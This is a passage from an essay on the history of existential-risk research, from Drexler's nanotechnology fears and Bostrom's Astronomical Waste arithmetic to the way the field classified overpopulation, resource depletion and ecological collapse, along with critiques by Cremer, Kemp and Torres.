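He also relied on the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had proposed in 1983. Suppose that the total number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that someone alive today is about the 60 billionth. If people should reason as though they were drawn at random from everyone who will ever live, being the 60 billionth is a thousand times more likely if the total is the smaller one. Someone who had given the smaller total a 1 per cent chance should then raise that to about 91 per cent. Critics deny that anyone is a random draw of this kind. Some add that each person is also more likely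 to exist in a world with more people, which exactly cancels the effect.

Bostrom took up the same argument before he wrote about existential risk in general. Harper's *Elites Against Extinction* (2021) begins its account of the field with Bostrom's 1999 article "The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking". Beard and Torres find that Leslie and Bostrom sort threats by cause in the same way. Bostrom also cites Leslie's book repeatedly, so Leslie's influence on him is well documented.

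### Objections to speaking of "humanity"

The word "humanity" can hide who causes a danger and who suffers from it. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg made this objection to similar language about climate change in 2014, because a small, rich minority had burned most of the fossil fuel. It applies even more clearly to nuclear weapons, since only five governments admitted to having them in 1983 and most people had no say in their use.

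Sagan did hold the five nuclear powers responsible. He warned that India, Brazil, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia could collapse "without a single bomb being dropped on their territories", and hoped that such countries would put pressure on those powers. His warning of a danger to everyone gave people outside the conflict a reason to demand a say in it.

The arithmetic is harder to defend. By Sagan's measure, a disaster that killed 500 million people in the poorest countries would be a millionth as bad as extinction, so a donor who ranked causes this way might do little about the disaster. The New York Review of Books raises a similar worry about Ord, that his reasoning would put unlikely extinction risks ahead of the real harm of climate change. Defenders can reply that extinction would kill the poor too, and that Parfit never called the 99 per cent war unimportant. But the ranking still affects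 who gets help, because money spent on one danger isn't available for another.

Harper makes a different charge, that fear of extinction has long served elites. He shows that early twentieth-century British eugenicists, who wanted to control human breeding, often presented their plans as a way to save civilisation or the species. The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics humanity would gradually destroy itself. Harper criticises Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020), a history of the idea of extinction, for never using the word "eugenics". He sees the eugenicists' ambition in today's plans for human enhancement, and notes that billionaires fund much of existential-risk research.

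Harper's history could have included Hermann Muller, who signed the Russell–Einstein manifesto and had earlier proposed using the sperm of outstanding men to improve the species. Beard and Torres find similar ideas in early environmental writing. They describe two books on population and soil erosion, by William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn, as full of racial prejudice and concern for the survival of "The West".

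Harper concedes that Huxley opposed the Nazi programme, and he doesn't claim that today's researchers are villains. His history gives good reason to ask who would choose the changes if people set out to redesign the species. It doesn't show that any particular danger is imaginary, since eugenicists could be wrong about breeding and Muller still right about radiation. Fear of extinction hasn't always suited the powerful, either. The theory of nuclear winter threatened the case for the Reagan administration's arms build-up, and according to Ross its fiercest critics included leading scientists at Lawrence Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons.

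## 1986–2003: How belief in technological abundance and fear of extinction joined

Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit argued about how much would be lost if humanity went extinct, but said little about future technology. Most of the people who made extinction a research field came from a different group, which in the 1980s and 1990s looked forward to machines that would end poverty, cure ageing and open up the solar system. These optimists founded the field because they thought machines powerful enough to do all this could also kill everyone.

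### Kahn's two subjects

Herman Kahn had already written about both catastrophe and abundance. He left RAND in 1961 to help found the Hudson Institute, and in *The Next 200 Years* (1976) he, William Brown and Leon Martel disputed the limits-to-growth school. They argued that the world was halfway through a transition of about 400 years, from a time when people were few, poor and at the mercy of nature to one when they would be numerous, rich and in control of it. For 2176 they projected about 15 billion people with an average income of about $20,000 in 1970s dollars, with wide margins of error for both figures. They expected growth to slow because richer people want fewer children, long before any important resource ran out.

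Kahn and his co-authors also thought that trying to stop growth was dangerous, since only a very repressive government could do it. The founders of existential-risk studies later used much the same argument. But Kahn mostly treated the danger of annihilation and the abundance he looked forward to as separate subjects, while Eric Drexler traced the danger to the abundance.

### Drexler's assemblers

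Drexler came to nanotechnology from the debate over resource limits, and his career links that debate to existential-risk studies. The Space Review reports that in the 1970s he supported space colonies as an answer to the shortages and environmental damage described in *The Limits to Growth*. He later became a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*.

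In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) proposed "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build things one atom at a time. An assembler could make almost anything from common materials, including another assembler. In one of his examples, each machine copies itself in a thousand seconds, so after 36 doublings, which take ten hours, there are 68 billion. Paul Ehrlich had applied the same doubling arithmetic to human population growth.

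Drexler called his tenth chapter "The Limits to Growth". He complained that the modellers behind the original book had described the limits to resources without first asking what technology could do. At a 1981 seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote, someone asked Mihajlo Mesarovic, who co-wrote the Club of Rome's second report, whether his model of the next century allowed for even one breakthrough on the scale of aircraft or computers. Mesarovic answered "No." Drexler pointed out that people used less than a ten-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and that the asteroids contain enough material to build a thousand times the Earth's land area. He argued that assemblers could put both within reach.

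Yet Drexler also thought that Malthus was "essentially right", and wrong chiefly about timing and details. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space people could settle would grow no faster than the cube of time, and a population growing by a fixed percentage each year must eventually outgrow it. At 1.7 per cent a year, roughly the world's rate when he wrote, the population would grow about 20 million-fold between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year of expansion, while the volume within reach would grow only eightfold. Drexler thought growth would reach its limits within one or two thousand years.

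Drexler also objected that forecasts of imminent limits implied nobody needed to learn how to control the technology race, since shortages would soon halt it. He suspected that people found this idea comforting, even though they felt they were facing hard facts. But he wrote that they lived in "a world that has no automatic brakes". This raised the question of where the race would lead, which he answered in his next chapter, "Engines of Destruction".

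Tough, omnivorous artificial bacteria could spread like pollen, he warned, and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo problem". Devastating the Earth with bombs would take masses of exotic hardware and rare isotopes, whereas a single speck of ordinary elements might be enough if it could copy itself. Both chapters rely on the same few abilities:

| What the machines could do | What people could gain | What could go wrong |
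|---|---|---|
| Copy themselves from common materials | Cheap solar power and spacecraft | Runaway copies destroy all life |
| Make almost anything, quickly | Wealth for the whole world | One state builds a decisive arsenal in days |
| Think and work without people | Rapid progress in medicine and engineering | A state that no longer needs its citizens gets rid of them |

Weaker machines would be less dangerous but also less useful, so Drexler looked for ways to control powerful ones. He proposed that some assemblers be able to copy themselves only a fixed number of times. Scientists would test others in sealed laboratories, each with a work space no wider than a human hair and a charge that would burn the contents if anyone broke in. Later, "active shields" would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria.

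Much of Drexler's confidence came from redundancy, meaning spare parts that take over when others fail. As with the valves and pumps in Norman Rasmussen's reactor study, the arithmetic works only if the parts fail independently. Drexler knew that a dozen spares are useless if they all share one design mistake, so he suggested that separate teams design them in different ways.

Drexler considered giving up the research but rejected the idea, because other scientists would continue it and any country that banned it would lose the lead to one that didn't. He thought only totalitarian policing of the whole world could stop the research indefinitely, and that such policing would be about as dangerous as the technology itself. So he wanted democracies to build assemblers first, and expected whoever led to use a temporary military advantage to keep rivals from catching up. But every rival can reason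 the same way, and a faster race leaves everyone less time to build defensive shields.

Nobody has built the general-purpose assembler Drexler proposed, and the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that it was impossible. Drexler was right that the modellers of the 1970s had underrated technology, though the evidence came from plant breeders and mining companies rather than from assemblers. His pairing of hope and fear has lasted better than his engineering ideas. In the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a 1991 book, he and his co-authors described both possible devastation on the scale of nuclear war and the prospect of unprecedented health and wealth. They also warned, as Kahn and Ehrlich had, that scenarios are not predictions.

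### The Extropians and Julian Simon

The Extropians made a creed of rejecting limits. They were a loose, mostly American group of programmers, philosophers and libertarians led by Max More, a philosopher from Bristol. They took their name from "extropy", the opposite of entropy. In his 1992 principles, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, More began with "Boundless Expansion": an unlimited lifespan, the removal of natural, social, biological and psychological limits, and expansion into the universe. By the 1996 version of *The Extropian Principles*, he had dropped "natural" from the list of limits. He later renamed the principle "Perpetual Progress" and called for an indefinite rather than an unlimited lifespan. These changes brought him closer to Drexler, who thought natural law would always limit growth.

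The Extropians drew on Julian Simon, who had won the bet on metals against Ehrlich. The *Extropian Principles reading list* of October 1997 included Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* and *Engines of Creation* among its first ten books, with a note that listing a book didn't imply full agreement. Simon had offered "a vision of receding limits, increasing resources and possibilities", in a passage reproduced in *Julian Simon, Optimist and Critic of Env. Pessimism*, and had asked readers to see people as a resource, not a burden. An article that ran in both The Observer and the Ottawa Citizen in 1995 described the Extropians as fighting "all that doomy stuff about finite resources".

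The two recommended authors disagreed, however, about how long growth could last. Simon wrote in 1995 that existing technology could supply an ever-growing population for seven billion years, while Drexler thought unchecked growth could last two thousand years at most. Simon wrote about copper and food and said little about abolishing death. The Extropians extended his confidence about resources to the human body.

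At least two founders of existential-risk studies belonged to this circle. The Philosophy for Life blog post *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* lists Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as members of an early mailing list, along with More, Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks also grew out of a talk he gave at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler still chaired at the time (Drexler 2001, *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*). In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, on the institute's website, Bostrom hoped that his paper might become one of the institute's white papers and assured readers that the point was not "to welter in gloom and doom".

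Bostrom had reason to reassure this audience. A writer on the Foresight Institute's blog later dismissed the enthusiasm for *The Limits to Growth* as "neo-Malthusian doom-mongering". But Bostrom also described a danger this audience could take seriously, because he thought the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology was the most likely cause of sudden extinction.

Some transhumanists found the combination uncomfortable. The IEET's *Rational Capitulationism* argued in 2009 that the number of existential risks and the chance of one occurring had both been rising since 1945. It argued that anyone who believed this should doubt that history was progressing at all.

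### Joy's proposal to give up some research

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He had read Drexler, and he cited John Leslie's estimate of a 30 per cent chance of extinction. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because a small group could use them without the rare materials that a nuclear weapon needs. He agreed with much of Drexler's chapter "Engines of Destruction", but he argued that people should give up research that is too dangerous, which Drexler had rejected. He pointed out that the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969.

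Most Extropians opposed Bill Joy's call to relinquish dangerous technologies. Max More replied with "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future", and Drexler had already argued that a ban stops only those who obey it. Joy's own example, the 1972 convention against biological weapons, partly supports them, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) tried to calculate what would slow down replicators that ate the biosphere. They would need energy and the right chemical elements, could spread only so fast, and would give off heat. He estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the world by only about 4°C would take some 20 months to finish. Faster ones would be hotter and easier to detect, so a vigilant world would have time to react. Freitas thus answered a fear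 of unlimited growth by calculating its limits, including the waste heat that had worried Hans Jonas. He still recommended a moratorium on artificial-life experiments in non-biological hardware, a narrow version of what Joy wanted.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid criticised both optimistic and pessimistic prophets of technology in their chapter of *The Invisible Future*. They thought that people who predict technology overlook the society that develops and uses it. New institutions might restrain a dangerous invention, they argued, and even a self-replicating machine depends on its surroundings for materials. They complained that writers like Joy imagined technology racing ahead while society stood still. This was nearly the reverse of Drexler's earlier complaint that the modellers assumed technology would stand still while everything else grew.

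Bostrom took a middle position in 2002. He doubted that bans could work, but wanted governments to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development. It changes the order in which inventions arrive without giving up the abundance expected from them.

### The argument of "Astronomical Waste"

A year later, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, set out how a very hopeful view of the future can make extinction the first priority. He began with the stars, which pour out energy that nobody uses. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, for which he cited Drexler, people might get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star. Simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

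10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds

at any one time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom put this at about 10²⁹ lives a second, though dividing by the three billion or so seconds in a century gives nearer 3 × 10²⁸. He also did the sum without simulated minds, allowing ten billion ordinary humans for each star. Even then, each second of delay costs more than ten trillion potential lives.

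Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay that people could cause, which would last years or decades, would waste little of the time available to settle them, while extinction would prevent settlement altogether. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

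He didn't show the working, but a simple model reproduces the figure. Let N be the number of people alive at any time in the settled future, T the number of years that future could last, p the chance that humanity survives to reach it, and d the delay. The expected value of the future is N × p × (T − d). Raising p by 0.01 exactly makes up for the delay when

N × (p + 0.01) × (T − d) = N × p × T, so d = 0.01T ÷ (p + 0.01)

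If the chance of survival is 90 per cent, the acceptable delay, d, is about 11 million years for a future that could last a billion years, and 11 years for one that could last only a thousand. Someone who expected civilisation to collapse within a century, as in the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, should accept only about 13 months of delay for the same gain in safety. The cornucopian premise therefore supports the catastrophist conclusion, because the longer the good future could last, the more delay it is worth accepting to protect it.

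The number of people, N, cancels out, so the rule of putting safety before speed depends on how long the future lasts. It would hold for a future of a billion years on Earth without any simulated minds. The huge populations matter when comparing reducing existential risk with helping people alive now. They are why Bostrom could tell utilitarians that existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

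The model also assumes that waiting is safe. If nuclear war and other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction until the new technology removes them, a ten-year delay cancels the gain of one percentage point. Someone who believes the risk is that high can accept everything Bostrom wrote about the value of the future and still want to develop the technology sooner.

Bostrom next considered people who think they have duties only to those who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction would take an average of about forty years of life from each of six billion people. He ranked this loss with other great tragedies such as poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't outrank everything else. However, if scientists learned to stop ageing, some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from the settlement of other galaxies. He argued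 that nobody should put this chance below about 1 per cent, because forecasts of technology have often been wrong. Even a small chance of billions of years of life is very valuable, but people growing old need the technology soon, so anyone who holds this view has to balance safety against speed.

Many transhumanists hoped to live for ever, which was a reason to develop technology quickly. Bostrom's case for putting safety first came from total utilitarianism and its concern for people who don't yet exist. Later writers have mostly forgotten the argument for speed. As the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes, they usually use the phrase for what would be lost if humanity never expanded, whereas Bostrom used it for what is lost through delay.

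### The charge of techno-utopianism

Critics object that Bostrom's reasoning defines catastrophe as the failure to reach a technological utopia. Cremer and Kemp make this objection most fully in *Democratising Risk* (2024), first circulated in 2021. They call the field's original and most influential outlook the techno-utopian approach, and find in it transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what people do now).

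Cremer and Kemp's main evidence is Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe. It includes any future in which humanity permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", meaning roughly the greatest possible control over nature and the highest possible productivity. By this definition, people who lived sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if a nuclear war had killed them all. Cremer and Kemp think few people would regard the two outcomes as morally equivalent.

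A defender can rightly reply that two outcomes may belong to the same category without being equally bad. But for anyone who simply adds up lives, Bostrom's 2003 estimates imply that the peaceful billion years would lose nearly as much as extinction would. Ten billion people on Earth would be one part in 10¹³ of his lower estimate of how many people could live at once, and one part in 10²⁸ of his higher one.

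Cremer and Kemp also argue that hardly anyone shares these beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association received 760 responses, 90 per cent of them from men. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may still be right, but they object to a small group relying on one when it gives advice on behalf of all humanity.

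They are especially worried about "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. Ehrlich's support for compulsory sterilisation shows that this can happen. They have in mind advice like Bostrom's, which allows for attacking a country that refuses to regulate a dangerous technology.

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods raise different objections to Bostrom's definition in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). They argue that it turns a posthuman future from a possibility into an obligation, and that it makes genocide look minor because some of humanity survives. They add that those who commit genocide often intend to remake humanity permanently. But a regime that did this to the whole world would meet Bostrom's definition, so this part of their objection applies more to what researchers chose to study than to the definition.

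Schuster and Woods illustrate the attitude they dislike with a definition by Émile Torres, who once described an existential risk as an event that "permanently prevents us from exploiting a large portion of our cosmic endowment". Torres has since become the best-known critic of such ideas. In essays published in 2021, Torres argued that if nearly all value lies in the far future, almost any harm to people alive today can seem justified. Torres also pointed out that the people who blame advanced technology for most of the danger insist that humanity must keep developing it. In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism, longtermism and several related movements together, and traced them to eugenics. These movements do share members, but people on the same mailing list may disagree, as Bostrom and the Extropians did about government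 surveillance and regulation.

In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative transhumanist visions of a posthuman future. They range from revolutionary change, through gradual improvement by the ethical use of enhancement, to reducing existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation last. Her *Staring into the Singularity* (2021) traces transhumanist ideas about freezing the dead, nanotechnology and superintelligence back to the 1960s. In *Cosmos-politanism*, Duncan Bell and Taillandier write that philosophers at leading universities, above all Oxford, have made transhumanism more respectable in the past three decades.

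This history supports the critics' account of where the field came from. The concern with extinction developed among transhumanists, including Bostrom and the others, who had begun to fear losing the posthuman future they wanted.

### What remains without transhumanism

Defenders of the field reply that people can want to prevent extinction without wanting to become posthuman. Jonas opposed remaking human beings but still held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. Sagan counted only people on Earth and assumed that the population would never grow. The case for preventing extinction doesn't even require counting future generations. On Bostrom's figures for 2003, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 60 million people then alive from losing forty years of life each. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit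 analysis would justify governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes, even counting only the present generation.

Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral theories give reasons to care about human extinction, and deny only that those theories also support strong longtermism. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much priority preventing extinction should have over other problems, and about the second half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

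Toby Ord tried to make that half less partisan in *The Precipice* by leaving open what humanity's potential is, so that later generations could work it out. This helps because people who don't want to become posthuman can still agree that a permanent world dictatorship would destroy something valuable. Cremer and Kemp would go further and separate the study of extinction and global catastrophe from any view about which futures are good. This would be fairly easy for asteroids and volcanoes. But researchers can't decide whether a stable, contented society with little new technology is a catastrophe without asking what people should want from the future.

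## 2002–2020: Where the field's classifications put overpopulation, resource depletion and ecological collapse

Between 2002 and 2020, researchers on existential risk drew up several lists of what might end humanity or ruin its future. Most lists ranked the environmental fears of the 1970s low or left them out. The researchers thought some of these disasters unlikely and expected people to recover from others. Overpopulation, which had frightened Paul Ehrlich's readers most, hardly appears in the lists.

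### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, taking some of the names from T. S. Eliot's line "Not with a bang but a whimper". The classes depend on whether humanity ever becomes a "posthuman" society, whose members have used technology to gain far greater abilities and much longer lives.

A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life on Earth. In a crunch, people survive but never become posthuman. A shriek is a posthuman world that achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, for instance because one superintelligent mind imposes its preferences on everyone. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything people value.

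Biodiversity loss and moderate global warming belong to none of these classes. Bostrom called them endurable, along with world recessions and temporary dark ages. He left biodiversity loss and air pollution off his list of bangs because he thought them too unlikely to kill everyone, and he excluded supervolcanoes and exploding stars for the same reason. The only environmental danger he included was runaway global warming, in which warming feeds on itself, as it may have done on Venus. He placed it last of eleven bangs, ranked roughly from most to least probable, and hoped that people would have the technology to stop it in time.

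Slow ecological decline fits this scheme badly. If soils and fisheries failed over three centuries until the last people died, the extinction would be too slow for a bang. It couldn't be a crunch, because nobody would survive, or a shriek or whimper, because both require a posthuman civilisation. Bostrom probably didn't intend this gap, because he considered a gradual loss of human fertility as a possible bang and rejected it as improbable rather than too slow.

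Bostrom didn't mention overpopulation in the paper. Besides the loss of fertility, his only worry about birth rates was that intellectually gifted people might have fewer children than others, until the species could no longer sustain an advanced society. British eugenicists had feared the same thing before the Second World War. Bostrom listed it as a possible crunch but largely dismissed it, because IQ scores had been rising and human evolution is too slow to matter before other developments overtake it.

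A Malthusian fear does appear among the whimpers, but it concerns the resources of space rather than the Earth's. Bostrom cited the economist Robin Hanson's argument that competing colonists might burn up these resources, because those who spent everything on sending out more probes would outnumber the rest. But Bostrom considered running out of resources an existential disaster only if it happened too early, since a humanity that eventually used up everything within its reach would already have achieved a good part of what it could.

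### Resource depletion as an obstacle to recovery

Resource depletion and ecological destruction share the first entry under crunches. Bostrom agreed with the forecasters of the 1970s that people are using up the resources an advanced civilisation needs. *Limits to Growth* had argued that this would bring civilisation down, but in Bostrom's account some other catastrophe destroys modern technology first. The survivors then fail to rebuild because earlier generations have already taken the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach.

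The chance of such a crunch is the chance of a collapse multiplied by the chance that the survivors never recover. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a collapse is 10 per cent and that survivors with untouched coal and ore would fail to recover 5 per cent of the time. The risk of a crunch is then 0.5 per cent. If depletion raises the chance of failure to 15 per cent, it triples the risk of a crunch to 1.5 per cent without making a collapse more likely. Bostrom gave no such figures, and nobody has good evidence for the chance of failure, because no industrial civilisation has ever had to start again.

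Bostrom didn't discuss how fuels and metals differ. Burning coal and oil uses them up, but much of the iron and copper already mined would remain in the ruins of cities, in a purer form than ore, so a shortage of easily extracted fuel looks like the greater obstacle to rebuilding. He did note that surviving records of modern technology would make rebuilding easier. He thought crunches much less probable than bangs, and advised readers not to focus mainly on them unless technological and economic development slowed substantially.

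### Rees, Posner and the 2008 book

Martin Rees gave the environment more space in *Our Final Century* (2003). The subtitle of the American edition lists environmental disaster with terror and error, and one chapter covers human threats to the Earth, including climate change and the loss of species. Rees also used a different standard from Bostrom's. He gave present civilisation roughly even odds of surviving the century, but it could collapse without humanity losing its long-term future.

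In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner concentrated on four dangers: asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, global warming and bioterrorism. He defined a catastrophe as an event that people think very improbable, and whose harm would be so great and sudden that it would seem a break with everything before it. An asteroid impact fits this definition well, but the loss of species doesn't, because it is gradual and already under way. Posner was especially concerned about abrupt warming, which fits better than gradual warming.

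*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, had a much lower threshold. The editors suggested that a disaster causing ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage would qualify. A large famine would easily meet this threshold. Yet none of the chapters on particular dangers is about overpopulation, resource depletion or the loss of species, and only one is about climate change. The book covers other disasters from which people would recover, so that can't be why the editors left these subjects out. They may have thought that other researchers already covered the environment well, or they may have chosen subjects closer to their own interests.

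### The revised classes of 2013

In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom replaced his four classes with new ones that depend on technological maturity, the standard Cremer and Kemp objected to.

- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches it, but in a way that is irreparably bad.
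- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches it with good prospects, then ruins them for good.

The new classes can include slow ecological decline. If it killed everyone, it would count as human extinction, however long it took. If it left survivors who could never rebuild, it would be what Bostrom called an unrecovered collapse, one form of permanent stagnation.

Bostrom also compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket can't stay where it is because it will run out of fuel, but burning less fuel may only make it fall, so it needs to reach orbit. In the same way, Bostrom thought humanity should look for a course that leads to lasting safety, which might involve using some resources faster for a while. This explains why he didn't regard high consumption as a catastrophe in itself. But the comparison assumes that orbit is within reach, meaning that new technology will arrive before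 the old resources run out. *The Limits to Growth* questioned that assumption, and an analogy can't show that the book was wrong.

### Whether there are too many people

In *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, published six years before *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2014) complained that people usually count the drawbacks of a larger population and ignore the benefits. He contrasted a hammer, which serves one user however many people there are, with a recorded song, which everyone can enjoy. Scientific discoveries, medical treatments and software are like the song, so each is worth more in a larger population. A larger population would also contain more people to create them.

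Ord conceded that the gains would shrink, because people tend to make the easiest discoveries first. But he pointed out that a doubled population could take the benefit as leisure. Twice as many researchers, programmers and artists could match today's output by working 20 hours a week instead of 40. Julian Simon had also treated people as a resource, but Ord added a moral argument about the worth of their lives.

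Campaigners sometimes speak of lowering the population by a billion. To show how much this might mean, Ord asked readers to imagine that nobody had ever lived in Britain or Ireland. Fewer than a billion people have ever lived there, and he thought their absence would have been a great loss, even if they had contributed nothing to anyone else. Philosophers who see no value in creating happy people would disagree.

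Even those who accept this value have to weigh it against the harm that crowding does to everyone else. Ord compared 5 billion very happy people with 10 billion who are almost as happy. The larger population has more total happiness but less per person. On the total view, the population should stop growing only when adding a person would harm others by more than that person's own life is worth. The average view usually favours stopping sooner.

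Ord thought it very unclear whether the population had passed the best size on either view, and he didn't conclude that the world has too few people. He distinguished hard limits, which may be absolute, from soft ones, which new technology and different habits can move. But on his approach, a large population is a disaster only through its effects on people's lives and on the planet that supports them. This may be why most of these classifications have no separate entry for overpopulation.

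### The list of 2015

In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, published *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation*, by Dennis Pamlin and the Future of Humanity Institute researcher Stuart Armstrong. They listed ecological catastrophe separately from extreme climate change, and used the term to mean a drastic fall in the amount of life that ecosystems can support. Neither overpopulation nor resource depletion is among the twelve risks.

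Pamlin and Armstrong chose twelve risks that might end civilisation or all human life. They gave tentative probabilities for most of them, but none for ecological catastrophe. Omitting a figure was more cautious than inventing one, but it left readers unable to compare the likelihood of ecological catastrophe with that of the other risks.

### Ord's figure for environmental damage

Ord largely kept Bostrom's definition in *The Precipice* (2020). He thought a shortage of fossil fuels might even reduce existential risk by limiting climate change. There are about 26 million litres of accessible fresh water for each person, and people could desalinate seawater for about a dollar per thousand litres. Like Simon, he expected higher prices to ease any shortage of metals. He knew of no material that was rare, essential, irreplaceable and hard to recycle, though one might exist.

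Ord's price for desalinated water is less reassuring for farming than for drinking. A kilogram of wheat takes at least several hundred litres of water to grow, and often more than a thousand. If farmers had to buy all of it at that price, the water could cost several times what the wheat usually sells for. Desalination could therefore keep people from dying of thirst while many still went hungry. Ord was asking only whether a shortage could destroy humanity's future, so this doesn't refute him, but a shortage could be terrible without coming close to that.

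Ord took the loss of species more seriously. In each of the great mass extinctions in the fossil record, at least 75 per cent of species died out, compared with about 1 per cent so far in the present one. But species now seem to be disappearing 10 to 100 times faster than they did then. Ord warned that such comparisons are difficult, and thought that human survival depends most on whether ecosystems keep purifying water, renewing soil and making the air breathable. Counting species is a poor guide to this, since an ecosystem may lose many rare beetles with little effect but depend heavily on a few kinds of soil bacteria.

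According to a review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage. He offered these figures only as rough orders of magnitude. He estimated the risk from artificial intelligence at one in ten, and the total from all causes at one in six.

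Ord gave all three risks the same one in 1,000 estimate, but for different reasons. Researchers can describe how a nuclear war might lead to famine and collapse, but Ord knew of no likely way for species loss or resource depletion to end humanity. His estimate for environmental damage therefore mostly reflects how little is known about the risk. According to Professional Security, he thought environmental damage might turn out to be the worst of the three, because people put so much pressure on the environment that it may hold dangers nobody has foreseen.

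This also explains an apparent contradiction in the Church Times review. The reviewer describes overpopulation, biodiversity loss and resource depletion as dangers that need not cause extinction, then lists "other environmental damage" among Ord's five largest risks. Ord doubted that the familiar dangers would destroy humanity's future, but he didn't want to rule out unfamiliar ones.

Some later writers have been more confident. Wagner (2026), in *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, considers three ways ecological breakdown might cause human extinction: the failure of systems that life depends on, a collapse that spreads from one ecosystem to others, and the loss of a resource people can't do without. Wagner calls the danger "essentially" a non-issue for human extinction and denies that it seriously threatens civilisation. The second claim needs more evidence than the first,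 because civilisation could collapse in many ways without humans going extinct.

Ord has since revised some of his judgements. *The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024) reviews climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence, but not other environmental damage. Ord now considers the climate risk lower. He explains that efforts to cut emissions have made the world safer, and that new evidence that the climate is less sensitive than people feared shows the danger was smaller all along.

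### Risk factors

*The Precipice* also discussed dangers that matter mainly because they make other catastrophes more likely. Ord called them existential risk factors, borrowing the idea from public health, where smoking is a risk factor for many diseases. His examples include environmental collapse, economic stagnation and a breakdown of international order.

To measure a factor's contribution, Ord compared two values of the total existential risk:

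contribution = risk as things stand − risk if the factor were at its lowest achievable level

Ord guessed that about a tenth of the century's existential risk would disappear if people could be sure that the great powers would stay at peace. He put the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points, some seventeen times his direct estimate for nuclear war. Most of the harm would come indirectly, for example if countries at war rushed to develop new weapons. Ord gave no comparable figure for environmental collapse, so his direct estimate of one in 1,000 may leave out most of its importance.

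### A famine that kills a billion people

If harvests failed around the world for several years and a billion people starved, about one in eight of those alive in 2020, the famine would be global in Bostrom's grid of scope and intensity. It would be terminal for everyone who died, and locally terminal for any people it wiped out. But about 6.8 billion people would remain, as many as in 2008. If they kept their knowledge and institutions and eventually recovered, the famine would be endurable for humanity as a whole. It would become existential only if it led to a collapse from which humanity never recovered.

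Because the test is permanence, the number of deaths alone doesn't determine whether a catastrophe is existential. A famine that killed seven billion people could still be endurable if the survivors rebuilt. Hunger and shortages are weak candidates for existential risk because people have often recovered from them and usually have time to respond. Bostrom warned that with existential risks, by contrast, there is no second chance to learn from a mistake.

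Treating the same famine as a risk factor gives a different picture. Hungry countries with nuclear weapons might fight over food, and governments short of money might neglect the safety of laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the century's existential risk is 16 per cent without the famine and 18 per cent with it, and that the famine has a 5 per cent chance of happening. The total risk is then

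0.95 × 16% + 0.05 × 18% = 16.1%

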